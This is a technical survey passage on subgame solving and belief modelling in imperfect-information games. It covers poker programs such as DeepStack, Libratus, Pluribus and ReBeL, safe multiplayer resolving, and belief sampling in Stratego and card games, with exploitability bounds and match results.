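Moravčík and colleagues call DeepStack's method *continual re-solving*. Whenever the program has to act, it solves a gadget game for the current public state, picks an action from the solution and throws the solution away. It keeps only two lists, its own range and the most that the opponent should be able to earn with each hand. At the start of a hand its range is uniform, and the values are what each starting hand is worth to her. It then updates the lists by three rules:

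1. When DeepStack acts, it multiplies the probability of each of its hands by how often the solution takes that action with the hand, and rescales. It replaces the opponent's values with the ones that the solution gives after the action.
2. When the dealer turns up cards, DeepStack deletes its own hands that contain them. It takes the opponent's values for those cards from the last solution.
3. When the opponent acts, DeepStack changes nothing.

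The third rule works even though it ignores the information her bet gives about her hand. Suppose that a pair of threes would earn her 40 chips if she checked and 10 if she bet. The stored value is 40, the value of her best action. If she bets, the next gadget still offers her 40 with threes, so the new strategy may let threes earn up to 40 after the bet. She could have had 40 by checking, so betting threes gains her nothing. Moravčík and colleagues prove that using the value of her best action in this way does not increase exploitability. The rule also makes both lists independent of the size of her bet, so DeepStack never has to translate the bet.

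DeepStack uses an estimate of her range only to speed up its first solve in each round, as described earlier.

Before the flop and on the flop, DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the betting round, where the network supplies values for both players' hands. From the turn on, it solves to the end of the game. It considers only a few bet sizes, which keeps each solve to about ten million positions and under five seconds on one graphics card. With this restriction, the method loses its theoretical guarantee.

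### Libratus

Libratus usually follows its blueprint for the first two rounds. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* argues that solving these rounds again during play would probably not help, because the blueprint already treats every hand separately there and solving during play would require a coarser abstraction.

When play first reaches the turn, Libratus computes both players' ranges from the blueprint and solves the rest of the hand by the unsafe method. After that it uses safe solving, and in each new gadget it draws its own hand from the range implied by its earlier play, including its play under the turn solution. It therefore relies only once, at the start of the turn, on the assumption that the opponent has followed the blueprint.

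The early rounds still matter for that one assumption. If she makes an unusual bet before the turn, Libratus translates it, which can distort her range. During its match against professionals, Libratus reduced this error overnight. It looked for first-round bet sizes that its opponents used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It then computed strategies for some of them and added these to the blueprint, so that it could use the probabilities of those exact bets in Bayes' rule.

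Brown and Sandholm tested the parts of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the program that had won the 2016 computer poker competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/h. With nested solving, but only the bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's own abstraction, Libratus won by 59 ± 28 mbb/h. With its full choice of bets, it won by 63 ± 28 mbb/h. So nearly all the gain came from nested solving, and bets outside Baby Tartanian8's abstraction added little.

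### Modicum

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* introduced Modicum to show that a program can solve subgames from the first round on using an ordinary laptop's hardware. Modicum never plays its blueprint and uses it only to estimate what happens beyond the subgame it is solving.

Modicum uses only unsafe solving in the first two rounds. After each of the opponent's actions, it solves a subgame that starts just before the action, as unsafe nested solving requires. The solution gives the probability that she takes that action with each hand, and Modicum uses these probabilities to update her range. It also takes its reply from the same solution. When the turn comes, Modicum solves once more with the unsafe method and then switches to safe solving, with payoffs taken from the previous solution.

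Modicum stops looking ahead at the end of the first or second round, so it needs values for the positions there. It lets the opponent choose how to play from the depth limit on, because a single value per position is not enough, as the rock-paper-scissors game with double stakes on scissors showed earlier. In that game, the second player could choose always rock, always paper or always scissors. He cannot see the first player's throw, so he must make the same choice whichever it was. If the first player always threw scissors, the second player would choose rock and win. Solving this shortened game gives the equilibrium mix.

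Poker has too many strategies for Modicum to offer the opponent all of them. It offers ten at the end of the first round, each built as an approximate best response to an earlier solution. At the end of the second round it offers four: the opponent's blueprint and three copies that lean toward folding, calling or raising. To make the copy that folds more, for example, it multiplies every folding probability by ten and rescales. The opponent chooses separately at each information set, so ten strategies at 100 information sets allow 10^100 combinations.

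The paper measured the effect of the number of values per position in flop hold'em, where the program had to respond to a bet missing from its blueprint. With one value, depth-limited solving was more exploitable than translating the bet into one the blueprint contained. With 16, its exploitability was close to that of a program whose blueprint had included the bet, and the subgames were about 10,000 times smaller than if they had run to the end of the game.

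In full hold'em the paper compared three versions of the program, with these results in mbb/h:

| Version | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Solving with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Solving with several strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Computing Modicum's blueprint and values took 700 core hours, compared with about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8's strategy. Modicum won by small margins, but its designers had avoided an easy way to win more, which was to use bet sizes that its two opponents would have had to translate.

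### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how Pluribus forms its beliefs. For each player, including itself, Pluribus stores the probability an outside observer would assign to each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Each pair starts at 1/1,326. Pluribus updates these probabilities only when a betting round ends. It multiplies each pair's probability by the probability of the player's actions in that round given that pair. It calculates the probability of those actions from the blueprint strategy if it has not yet searched during the hand, and from the result of its latest search if it has.

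This is unsafe solving for every opponent at once. Brown and Sandholm chose it partly for speed, because players in a six-player game fold most hands at their first decision, and an unsafe solver can ignore any hand with zero probability. This made the search about four times faster. The safety guarantee of the gadget methods would not carry over to six players anyway.

To make unsafe solving less risky, Pluribus starts each search at the beginning of the current betting round, even if several players have already acted. The solver can then change its assumptions about how opponents bet earlier in that round, and only their assumed play in previous rounds stays fixed. Brown and Sandholm add that unsafe solving tends to work well when it starts just after a chance event with many outcomes, such as the flop. That seems plausible, because an opponent has to decide which hands to continue with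 before seeing the flop, and hands that exploit the program on one flop may not do so on another. Starting there doesn't guarantee a good result, though, since the unsafe solution that lost 396.8 mbb/h in large flop hold'em also started just after the flop.

Pluribus searches when a new round begins, and again if an opponent makes a bet that the current solution does not contain. It adds the bet and solves again from the start of the round. The new solution could contradict the actions Pluribus has already taken. For example, bets A and B might lead to identical situations, so that neither is better. The first search returns "always A", and Pluribus bets A. After an unexpected raise, the second search returns "always B". The second solution's strategy after A would then be meaningless, because that solution never bets A.

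Pluribus therefore freezes the probabilities of the actions it has already taken, but only for the hand it actually holds. For the other hands it could hold, the second search can assign different betting probabilities than the first search did. The range Pluribus takes into the next round comes from the second search, even though it chose those earlier actions using the first.

Pluribus also deliberately updates its ranges with a different strategy from the one it plays. It acts on the strategy from the final iteration of its solver, which has mostly dropped the bad actions that still have a little weight in the average over iterations, but it updates its ranges with that average. Pluribus might bet a given hand half the time in the average strategy, but always or never in the final iteration. Brown and Sandholm accept this mismatch because they consider the final iteration too unpredictable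 for anyone to exploit.

On the first round, Pluribus normally follows its blueprint. It searches on this round only if an opponent's raise differs by more than $100 from every raise size in the blueprint and at most four players remain. Otherwise it maps the raise to a size in the blueprint. First-round searches stop at the end of the round. On the second round, if more than two players were still in at the start, searches stop when the next card is dealt or right after the second raise, whichever comes first. All other searches run to the end of the game.

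Where a search stops in Pluribus, each remaining player, including the searching player, chooses one of four strategies. These are again the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. In Modicum only the opponent had this choice, which made the program play too defensively.

### How errors carry over from one solve to the next

Suppose half of an opponent's hands on the flop are strong and half are weak, and she bets every hand on both the flop and the turn. The program applies Bayes' rule with a fixed blueprint in which weak hands bet half as often as strong ones. After the flop bet, it calculates that a third of her hands are weak. After the turn bet, it calculates that a fifth are, although half still are. When she makes a pot-sized bet on the river, the program uses 0.8 for *v*, but the true value is 0.5. It folds every time, which costs it a quarter of the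 pot on average if she always bets.

The errors multiply because the program applies the same wrong frequencies in each round. Solving again in each round can limit this. In the river example, a program that believes *v* is 0.2 and one that believes it is 0.5 both expect one bluff for every two strong hands. After a bet, both conclude that Player 1 is strong two thirds of the time, so their earlier disagreement disappears. The remaining error comes from the latest bet, if she does not bluff as often as the solution assumes. Real ranges are more complicated, and the disagreement may not disappear completely.

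A program that stores a value for each of the opponent's hands instead of a range avoids this problem, but errors in those values carry over, because each solve takes its values from the previous solution. If the stored value for a hand is too high, the new strategy can give away the difference. If it is too low, the solver may be unable to hold the hand to that value, and will sacrifice too much against other hands in trying.

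Moravčík and colleagues prove a bound on how these errors add up. If every solve runs *T* iterations of CFR and the errors in the estimated values at the depth limit add up to at most ε, then after *d* further solves the program's exploitability is at most

(*d* + 1) *k*/√*T* + (2*d* + 1) *j*ε,

where *k* and *j* are constants that depend on the game. Each extra solve adds *k*/√*T* because the solver stops early. It also adds 2*j*ε, half for errors in the stored values and half for errors in the new estimates at the depth limit. With eight further solves, the first term is nine times what it was after the initial one. Undoing that takes 81 times as many iterations, and no number of iterations reduces the second term.

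The theorem assumes that the stored values are what a best-responding opponent could earn. DeepStack stores what she earns by playing the strategy the solver computed for her, which is slightly less. In tests on smaller games, this generally made the program less exploitable, although no proof covers this choice. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that every inexact solve gives a best-responding opponent a little more than it should, and that storing slightly low values offsets this excess.

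### Matches against professionals

The table gives the results in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Won per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 |
| Libratus | 4 specialists in two-player hold'em, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 ± 77 |
| Pluribus | 5 professionals at the same table | 10,000 | 48 ± 49 |
| Pluribus (five copies) | 1 professional at the same table | 10,000 | 33 ± 29 |

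DeepStack's opponents came from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker. Each had four weeks in late 2016 to play 3,000 hands, with prizes for the best three, and 11 finished. The raw result was 492 ± 220 mbb/h. The narrower interval comes from AIVAT, which estimates and subtracts the effect of luck in the cards and in the program's own random choices. The top finisher beat DeepStack by 515 mbb/h, but his AIVAT-adjusted result was an estimated loss of 70 ± 119 mbb/h.

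Local best response lost to DeepStack by at least 383 mbb/h in each of four settings. This rules out the crude weaknesses that the method found in older programs, though a low score in this test is weak evidence of low exploitability.

The rates for DeepStack and Libratus are not comparable. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown it beating the best earlier programs. Libratus played four specialists over 20 days in January 2017, for a prize pool of $200,000. They had much more time to look for weaknesses than DeepStack's opponents, and Libratus still beat each of them.

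For the first Pluribus match, Brown and Sandholm picked five players a day for 12 days from a pool of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars. The players knew which seat was Pluribus and could study its habits, and Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents. In the second match, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Elias lost by 40 mbb/h and Ferguson by 25, but only Elias's loss was statistically significant on its own.

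The interval for the first match just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm report a significant win (*p* = 0.028) because they used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents. A two-sided test like the one Moravčík and colleagues used would give a *p*-value of about 0.056.

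## Treating the pair of distributions as the state of the game

A program that stops looking ahead before the end of a hand needs values for the positions where it stops. In poker these values depend on both players' ranges, so DeepStack's network takes both ranges as input.

### One position with several values

Kuhn poker, a tiny three-card game, shows how much the ranges matter. Each player puts in one chip and gets a jack, a queen or a king. Player 1 acts first and here checks. Player 2 can also check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet one more chip, in which case Player 1 calls or folds.

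Suppose Player 1 always checks with the jack and the queen, and checks with the king always, two thirds of the time, or never. For each of these three strategies, the table gives the probabilities that an observer who knows her strategy would assign to each player's card after she checks. It also gives her average result in chips, including the first chip, if both players play perfectly from then on.

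| She checks the king | Her jack, queen, king | His jack, queen, king | Her result | She calls a bet with the queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.06 | 33% |
| Two thirds of the time | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38 | −0.21 | 44% |
| Never | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | −0.67 | 67% |

Her distribution in the middle row is an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Player 2 has not acted, but his distribution changes too, because the players cannot hold the same card.

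Her best play changes with the value. If she rarely has a king after checking, Player 2 can bluff more safely with his jack, so she has to call more often with the queen to stop him. The public state is the same in all three rows, so a value function that took only the public state as input would be wrong in at least two of them.

A *public belief state* is the public state together with a probability distribution over each player's possible hands.

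### The referee

Brown and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why the pair of distributions can serve as the state of a game. Each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In the modified game, only a referee sees the cards. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to take each action with each card, and the referee draws an action from the probabilities she announced for her actual card. Both players then update their beliefs about both cards by Bayes' rule.

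Nobody has private information in this second game, so each state has a single value, as in chess. But a state consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and a move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action. In hold'em, a state has 2,652 probabilities, 1,326 for each player.

The two games are equivalent only if the players of the original game know each other's strategies as well as if they had announced them. Brown and colleagues assume that the strategies are *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know them, each knows that the other does, and so on. The assumption covers any search algorithm a player uses, but not the outcomes of the algorithm's random draws.

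The assumption holds in self-play, where one program chooses both strategies. It also suits partners who can agree on conventions beforehand. Sokota and colleagues describe a game in which one partner secretly picks a side of a coin and the other tries to pick the same side. If the second partner knows that the first picks heads with probability *p*, the pair succeeds with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, so they can always succeed by agreeing on heads.

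For a team like this, Garrido-Merchán describes an imaginary coordinator who sees only the public information and gives each member a rule for acting on her private information. The number of possible rules grows very quickly. With three members, each with eight possible private observations and four actions, there are about 2.8 × 10^14 combinations of rules for a single turn.

A real opponent does not announce her strategy. Brown and colleagues defend the assumption that each player knows the other's strategy by noting that an adversary who plays repeatedly would eventually work out the program's. People can do this quickly. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles, says that strong human players beat an earlier program after adapting over a few games. But this justifies assuming only that the opponent knows the program's strategy, not that the program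 knows hers.

### Hand values from the slope

A CFR solver needs a value for every hand at each stopping point, but a public belief state has a single value for each player. Brown and colleagues prove that the hand values follow from the slope of that single value.

In the river example, where Player 1's hand is unbeatable with probability *v* and otherwise worthless, correct play earns her *V*(*v*) = 1.5*v* if *v* is at most ⅔, and 1 if it is higher. If Player 2's strategy is fixed, each of her hands earns a fixed amount, so her average is a straight line in *v*. Player 2 picks the strategy whose line is lowest at the current *v*. That line touches the graph of *V* there, and its height at *v* = 1 is the value of the strong hand, while its height at *v* = 0 is the value of the weak one. In terms of the slope *V*′,

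strong hand = *V* + (1 − *v*)*V*′, and weak hand = *V* − *vV*′.

At *v* = 0.4, *V* is 0.6 and the slope is 1.5, so the strong hand is worth 1.5 and the weak hand 0, as in the direct calculation. Above ⅔ the slope is zero and both hands are worth 1, because Player 2 always folds. At exactly ⅔ the graph has a corner, and any slope from 0 to 1.5 is valid. Each of these slopes corresponds to one of Player 2's equilibrium strategies, so the hand values are not unique there, although *V* is.

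A network could therefore learn one number per public belief state, but Brown and colleagues train theirs to return a value for every hand because the solver uses the hand values directly.

### Learning the values by self-play

Their program, ReBeL, learns these values from games against itself. It repeats four steps:

1. Starting from a public belief state, build the game tree as far as a depth limit, which in poker is the end of the current betting round.
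2. Run CFR on this tree. On each iteration, compute the ranges at every stopping point from the current strategies, and use the network's hand values for those ranges.
3. Average the hand values at the start of the tree over all iterations, and add them to the network's training data.
4. Pick an iteration at random and play its strategies until a stopping point. Start again from there. To explore, one player acts at random a quarter of the time.

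The fourth step draws an iteration at random because the network has to be accurate for the ranges that come up on every iteration, including early ones. Brown and colleagues prove that the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of iterations per solve. The proof assumes an idealized value function that stores the latest result for every state encountered, which a neural network does only approximately.

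DeepStack's designers trained its network on ranges generated at random with the help of poker knowledge. Brown and colleagues compare training on random ranges to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. They tested random ranges against self-play in a version of hold'em with no betting before the turn, which has about 2 × 10^11 information sets. A network trained on purely random ranges learned nothing useful. With a network trained by self-play, their program was about as exploitable as a strategy computed by 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. Top poker programs typically run between 100 and 1,000 iterations.

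### Playing a randomly chosen iteration

When ReBeL plays a real opponent, it has no access to the opponent's strategy, so it cannot compute the current public belief state. If it took the opponent's range from the average strategy in its own solution, it would be using unsafe solving.

It needs no gadget. As in training, it picks one iteration of the solver at random, plays that iteration's strategy, and computes both ranges as if the opponent had played that strategy too.

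Suppose a solver for ordinary rock-paper-scissors runs three iterations. The first player leans toward rock, then paper, then scissors, and the second player replies with paper, then scissors, then rock. An opponent who knew which iteration the program had drawn could beat its reply. If she knows only that each iteration is equally likely, she faces the equilibrium mix.

CFR makes the replies balance in this way over many iterations. The first player's regrets become small, so no throw would have earned her noticeably more than she did, averaged over the iterations. She earned at most zero on average in each iteration, because the reply was the best one to her mix. So no throw can earn her noticeably more than zero against the average of the replies. The program's strategy as a whole can therefore be safe even if its belief about her is wrong in every hand.

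The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games. Suppose the network's error is at most δ at every stopping point, and each solve runs *T* iterations. The proof then shows that the program's strategy is within about

δ*C*₁ + *C*₂/√*T*

of an equilibrium, where *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the game. (The theorem as printed multiplies the second term by δ as well. A perfect network would then give an exact equilibrium after a single iteration, and the steps of the proof do not support that.)

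The guarantee has conditions that Sokota and colleagues count as drawbacks. The program has to keep the chosen iteration's strategy until the end of the subgame, so it cannot solve again partway through. It also has to run the same number of iterations as in training. It might randomly choose an early iteration with a terrible strategy, though newer versions of CFR make this unlikely by giving early iterations little weight.

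The poker program also departs from the theory. Its version of CFR takes the ranges at stopping points from the average strategy so far, and Brown and colleagues have no proof that their efficient implementation of this is sound. They kept it because it played better. It beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4 mbb/h, while an otherwise identical program using the proven version lost by 10 ± 3. (The margins for ReBeL are one standard error.)

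ReBeL also beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/h and local best response by 881 ± 94. Over 7,500 hands, it beat Dong Kim, who had lost the least of the four professionals in the Libratus match, by 165 ± 69. ReBeL did not group any hands and never took more than five seconds for a decision. However, Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/h, so these results do not show that ReBeL was the stronger program.

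Brown and colleagues could measure exploitability directly in small versions of Liar's Dice. In the three larger versions, ReBeL's exploitability with 1,024 iterations per solve was at most 0.015 to 0.024, depending on the version. CFR on the whole game reached 0.001 to 0.002 with the same number of iterations, but solving the whole game soon becomes impossible as the game grows.

### Student of Games

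*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) also trains a network on public belief states by self-play, but keeps the gadget. Like DeepStack, the program stores its own range and a value for each of the opponent's hands. Within the gadget, it mixes the opponent's range from the current solve equally with the one from the previous search.

The program alternates between running CFR on its current search tree and adding positions that look important, so the tree has no fixed depth. It can also search longer in a match than it did in training, which ReBeL's guarantee does not cover. Schmid and colleagues prove a bound on exploitability that shrinks as the network improves and the solver runs longer. The bound is proportional to 5*D* + 2, where *D* is the number of times the program solves again during a game.

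The same algorithm plays games with and without hidden information. In chess and Go, each player's range is a single number because no information is hidden. In hold'em, the algorithm beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/h. In Scotland Yard, where detectives chase a player whose location is usually hidden, it won 55% of games against the previous best program, even when that program ran 10 million simulations per search. But its generality makes it weaker at Go, where it won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, which is designed for games without hidden information.

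### Equilibria that do not carry over

The referee's game and the original game have the same value, but an equilibrium strategy in one may be poor in the other. Garrido-Merchán says informally that equilibria carry over. Sokota and colleagues show that they may not, and call this the *non-correspondence problem*. This is the same fixed-belief problem that makes unsafe solving exploitable.

In one of their examples, both players end up with bad strategies. Player 1 secretly decides whether a game of matching pennies will be fair or rigged. Player 2, who does not know which, either opts out, so that nobody wins anything, or chooses heads or tails. If Player 2 plays, Player 1 then chooses a side without seeing Player 2's choice. If the game is rigged, Player 1 wins 1. If it is fair, Player 2 wins 1 when the sides match and Player 1 wins 1 when they differ.

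In one equilibrium with a referee, Player 1 announces a fair game, Player 2 announces an even mix of heads and tails, and Player 1 then announces that she always chooses heads. If she announced a rigged game, Player 2 would opt out. If he favored heads or tails, she would choose the other.

Without the announcements, both strategies are as bad as possible. Player 1 can beat Player 2's even mix every time by rigging the game, and Player 2 can beat Player 1's strategy every time by choosing heads. In the original game, Player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to opt out.

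Partners do not have this problem, because neither wants to punish the other. Any reply that is best against the announced strategy is good for both.

### Making every subgame have one solution

Sokota and colleagues prove that the first decision in an equilibrium of the referee's game always belongs to an equilibrium of the original game. This can fail for later decisions, when a player can choose freely among equally good replies. The safe reply is one of these, so a solver would have to find it if there were no ties.

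They remove the ties with a Kullback–Leibler penalty like the one Kubicek and colleagues use, with weight α and a fixed reference strategy. If the reference gives every action some probability, every subgame has exactly one equilibrium for any positive α. The first decision is then correct, and the rest of the equilibrium solves the subgame that follows. Because that subgame has no other solution, the solver must find the rest of the equilibrium. The same argument applies at each later decision.

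The penalty changes the game slightly, so the result is not an exact equilibrium. Its exploitability is at most α*T*|log ε|, where *T* is the number of moves and ε is the lowest action probability in the reference. Lowering α makes this bound arbitrarily small.

In the rock-paper-scissors game with double stakes on scissors, with α = 0.1 and a reference that throws each equally often, the first player's unique equilibrium strategy is to throw rock 41.3% of the time, paper 38.6% and scissors 20.1%. Against this mix, the second player earns 0.017 on average with rock and 0.010 with paper, and loses 0.055 with scissors. Without the penalty he would always throw rock, which loses 1 per game to paper. With the penalty, his best reply is the same mix as hers, which is exploitable by only 0.017, compared with the bound of 0.22.

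Sokota and colleagues tested the idea on this game and on Kuhn poker. Without a penalty, the solution of the referee's game improved steadily, but the resulting strategies for the original game remained highly exploitable. With a fixed penalty, exploitability settled at a small positive level. It fell to zero when they gradually reduced the penalty.

The penalty also makes strategies easier for a network to learn. Without it, Player 2 in the river example calls half the time when *v* is just below ⅔ and never when it is just above. With a penalty, the equilibrium strategy changes continuously with the beliefs. A program can also solve again at any point, with any number of iterations and without a gadget. Sokota and colleagues did not compare the method with ReBeL in a large game.

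However, the beliefs have to come from the penalized equilibrium. If the second player in the example believed that the first throws exactly 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, the equilibrium without a penalty, every throw would earn him zero. The penalty alone would then decide his reply, and he would play each throw a third of the time. An opponent who always throws rock would win a third of a point per game against him. These beliefs differ from those of the penalized equilibrium by less than two percentage points, but they raise his exploitability from 0.017 to 0.33.

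A better reference makes this less of a problem. If the reference is the blueprint, the solver returns the blueprint's reply when all replies earn the same. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the blueprint has exploitability ε and the penalty's weight is η, the two players' divergences from the blueprint in the solution add up to at most ε/η. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.2, the bound is 0.05.

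## More players, and hidden states too numerous to list

The methods described so far depend on two features of heads-up poker. The program loses whatever its opponent gains, and each player has only 1,326 possible hands, few enough for a program to list. Poker with three or more players lacks the first feature, and Stratego and Fog of War chess lack the second.

### When value moves between opponents

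The two-player safety theorem holds because an opponent who cannot gain from a new strategy cannot hurt the program either. With three players, a change by the program can also move money from one opponent to the other. In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, published in November 2026, Boning Li and Longbo Huang give an example in which the program chooses A or B, Player 2 stays or leaves, and Player 3 has no decision.

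| Program | Player 2 | Program earns | Player 2 earns | Player 3 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stays or leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Stays | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | Leaves | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the blueprint, the program chooses A and Player 2 stays, and nobody can gain by doing anything else. If the program switches to B, it still earns nothing as long as Player 2 stays, but she now loses 1 by staying. She can avoid the loss by leaving, and the program then loses 1. A gadget's test of Player 2 does not detect this problem, because the most she can earn is still zero. Only the test of Player 3 detects it, because Player 3 earns 1 more than under the blueprint. A safety check therefore has to count the gains of every opponent, including those the change did not hurt.

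Li and Huang measure harm by the *best-response gap*, the largest amount any one player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Here the switch to B raises this gap from 0 to 1.

With more than two players, the gadget also gives the wrong weights to the positions where a subgame begins. To compute the value of Player 2's hand, a program should weight each position by the reach probabilities of chance and every player except Player 2. The standard gadget uses only those of chance and the program, which is correct in a two-player game but leaves out the third player's reach probability in a three-player game.

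Suppose Player 3 is dealt strong and weak hands equally often, and the blueprint has him raise with every strong hand and one weak hand in ten. After he raises, he is strong 10 times out of 11. The gadget does not account for his raise, so in it he is strong half the time. This makes a medium hand look far better for Player 2 than it is, so she chooses to enter the subgame even if the program has not changed its strategy.

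Li and Huang construct a game in which no player could gain more than 0.0014 by leaving the blueprint. In the gadget, however, two opponents appear to gain 0.46 and 0.74 with certain hands, even though the program still plays that blueprint. No single set of weights is correct for both opponents, because the correct weights for Player 2 leave out her reach probability and those for Player 3 leave out his. In all 40 poker tests, which used different blueprints, subgames and weights, the gadget showed an apparent gain for at least one opponent.

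### Checking the solution afterwards

Li and Huang therefore let the program solve the subgame however it likes and then check the result. They prove that the new strategy raises the best-response gap by at most the sum of four terms:

1. The amount the program could have gained in the subgame against the blueprint's opponents, which the blueprint left unclaimed.
2. The part of that amount that the new strategy still fails to collect.
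3. The extra amount that each opponent can earn in the subgame compared with the blueprint, weighted by how often the others' play leads there and added up over all opponents.
4. A bound on how much the players' total winnings can change. This is zero in poker unless the house takes a cut of the pot.

The first term can be large even when the program has done nothing risky. Suppose Player 2 could end a two-player game at once and win 1, but the blueprint has her enter a subgame where the program wins nothing from her, though it could win 1. If the program starts winning that 1, her gain from ending the game at once rises from 1 to 2, so the gap doubles. The most she can win from the program is still 1, so an update can raise the gap without making the program easier to beat.

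To compute the third term, the program needs one best response per opponent, only within the subgame. If the bound is above a chosen tolerance, the program keeps its blueprint.

Li and Huang tested this on three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, with blueprints of varying quality. They set the tolerance at 0.02 antes and called an update harmful if it raised the gap by more than that.

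| Game | How the program solves the subgame | Harmful updates | Updates accepted by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn | Gadget weighted by all players' reach | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc | Best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc | Gadget weighted by all players' reach | 2% | 87% |

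The check rejected every harmful update, but it also rejected some harmless ones. With the standard gadget, about three in ten Kuhn updates and one in eight Leduc updates were harmless but rejected. The last method for each game uses the weights of unsafe solving, as Pluribus does, and it did no worse than the methods that use weights designed for two-player safety.

A simpler precaution, moving only a quarter of the way from the blueprint to the standard gadget's solution, also reduced harmful updates in Kuhn poker from 29% to 2%.

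The check is much faster than solving. In six-player Kuhn poker, it took 27 seconds, while a gadget solve took a median of about 170 minutes. But the theorem covers only one player's update at a time, in a subgame solved to the end of the game. Pluribus sometimes stops its search earlier and estimates the rest, and an opponent's real best response may lie outside the few continuations included in the search. Li and Huang leave that case open.

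### How hard it is to find the possible positions

A heads-up hold'em subgame starts from at most 1.6 million pairs of hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. In Fog of War chess, a player sees only her own pieces and the squares they can move to, so she may have to consider a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion. A full subgame also includes the positions her opponent could not tell apart from these, and can contain 10^18 positions.

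Bayes' rule weights each position, but a program first has to find the positions. Solinas and colleagues prove that finding even one position can be intractable. In their example, Player 1 secretly sets a row of switches. After every later move, everyone sees a randomly chosen true statement of the form "switch 3 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on". Finding a setting that fits all the statements is the satisfiability problem 3-SAT, which has no efficient general method unless P = NP.

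Listing all the positions is efficient exactly when their number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the game. The number of deals is a polynomial in *n* if each player gets two cards from a deck of *n*, but it grows exponentially with *k* if each gets *k* cards. In the trick-taking game Oh Hell with a full deck, more than 10^61 histories can be consistent with what the players have seen.

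In trick-taking games, however, finding one consistent deal is easy, and a program can get from there to others. The method that Solinas and colleagues propose starts with any deal that fits the cards played and the suits that players have shown they lack. It then repeatedly suggests a small exchange of cards between hands. It accepts the exchange if the assumed strategies make the observed play at least as likely with the new deal as with the old one. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so a deal that makes the play half as likely gets through half the time. (A further factor corrects for deals that allow different numbers of exchanges.)

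The program needs only the ratio, so it never computes the sum over all deals in the denominator of Bayes' rule. In one test, 8,000 exchanges gave a good estimate of a position's value, while the direct method had to go through 544,320 histories. Solinas and colleagues did not test whether this improves play or prove how many exchanges a larger game would need.

### Learning to guess the hidden pieces

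Ataraxos, a Stratego program first presented in November 2025, uses a neural network to compute its beliefs. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe training one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both through self-play. They then trained a third, the *belief network*, on games between copies of the finished program. The records of these games include every hidden piece's true identity, so the network can learn to predict it from what the player could see.

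The belief network samples the opponent's pieces one square at a time, conditioning each on those already placed, so it won't place the flag twice. Each run produces a complete arrangement, with approximately the probability that Bayes' rule gives it if the opponent plays the program's own strategy. The poker solvers' beliefs rest on the same assumption, but the network samples from the distribution without writing it out.

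Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network.
2. For each move it might make, it plays the game forward from these arrangements, up to 40 moves deep, using its move network for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the positions it reaches, which gives a value for each candidate move.
4. It shifts its move probabilities toward the better moves by one step, and draws its move from the result.

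The fourth step keeps the new strategy close to the network's by using the same kind of penalty as the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. If two moves start out equally likely and the search estimates that one is worth 0.01 more, that move's probability rises only to about 61%.

In tests, the search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, a gap at which the stronger player normally scores about 67%. Without the penalty that ties the search to the move network, the rating fell to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then overfits to quirks of its own move network that other opponents do not share. This is a practical case of the fixed-belief problem, in a game where nobody can compute exploitability.

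They also replaced the belief network with the beliefs that would follow if the opponent moved at random, which gave a rating of 2148. The learned beliefs therefore account for a little more than half the gain from searching, though the error margins of the two ratings overlap.

In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, a player faces about 2^101 possible hidden states when a battle starts. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, built a program that samples possible opposing decks and searches each as if it were known. Against the game's champion program, it won 50.5% of games when it assumed that any available card was equally likely, 56.6% when it used the decks that another strong program tends to draft, and 59.6% when it knew the exact deck.

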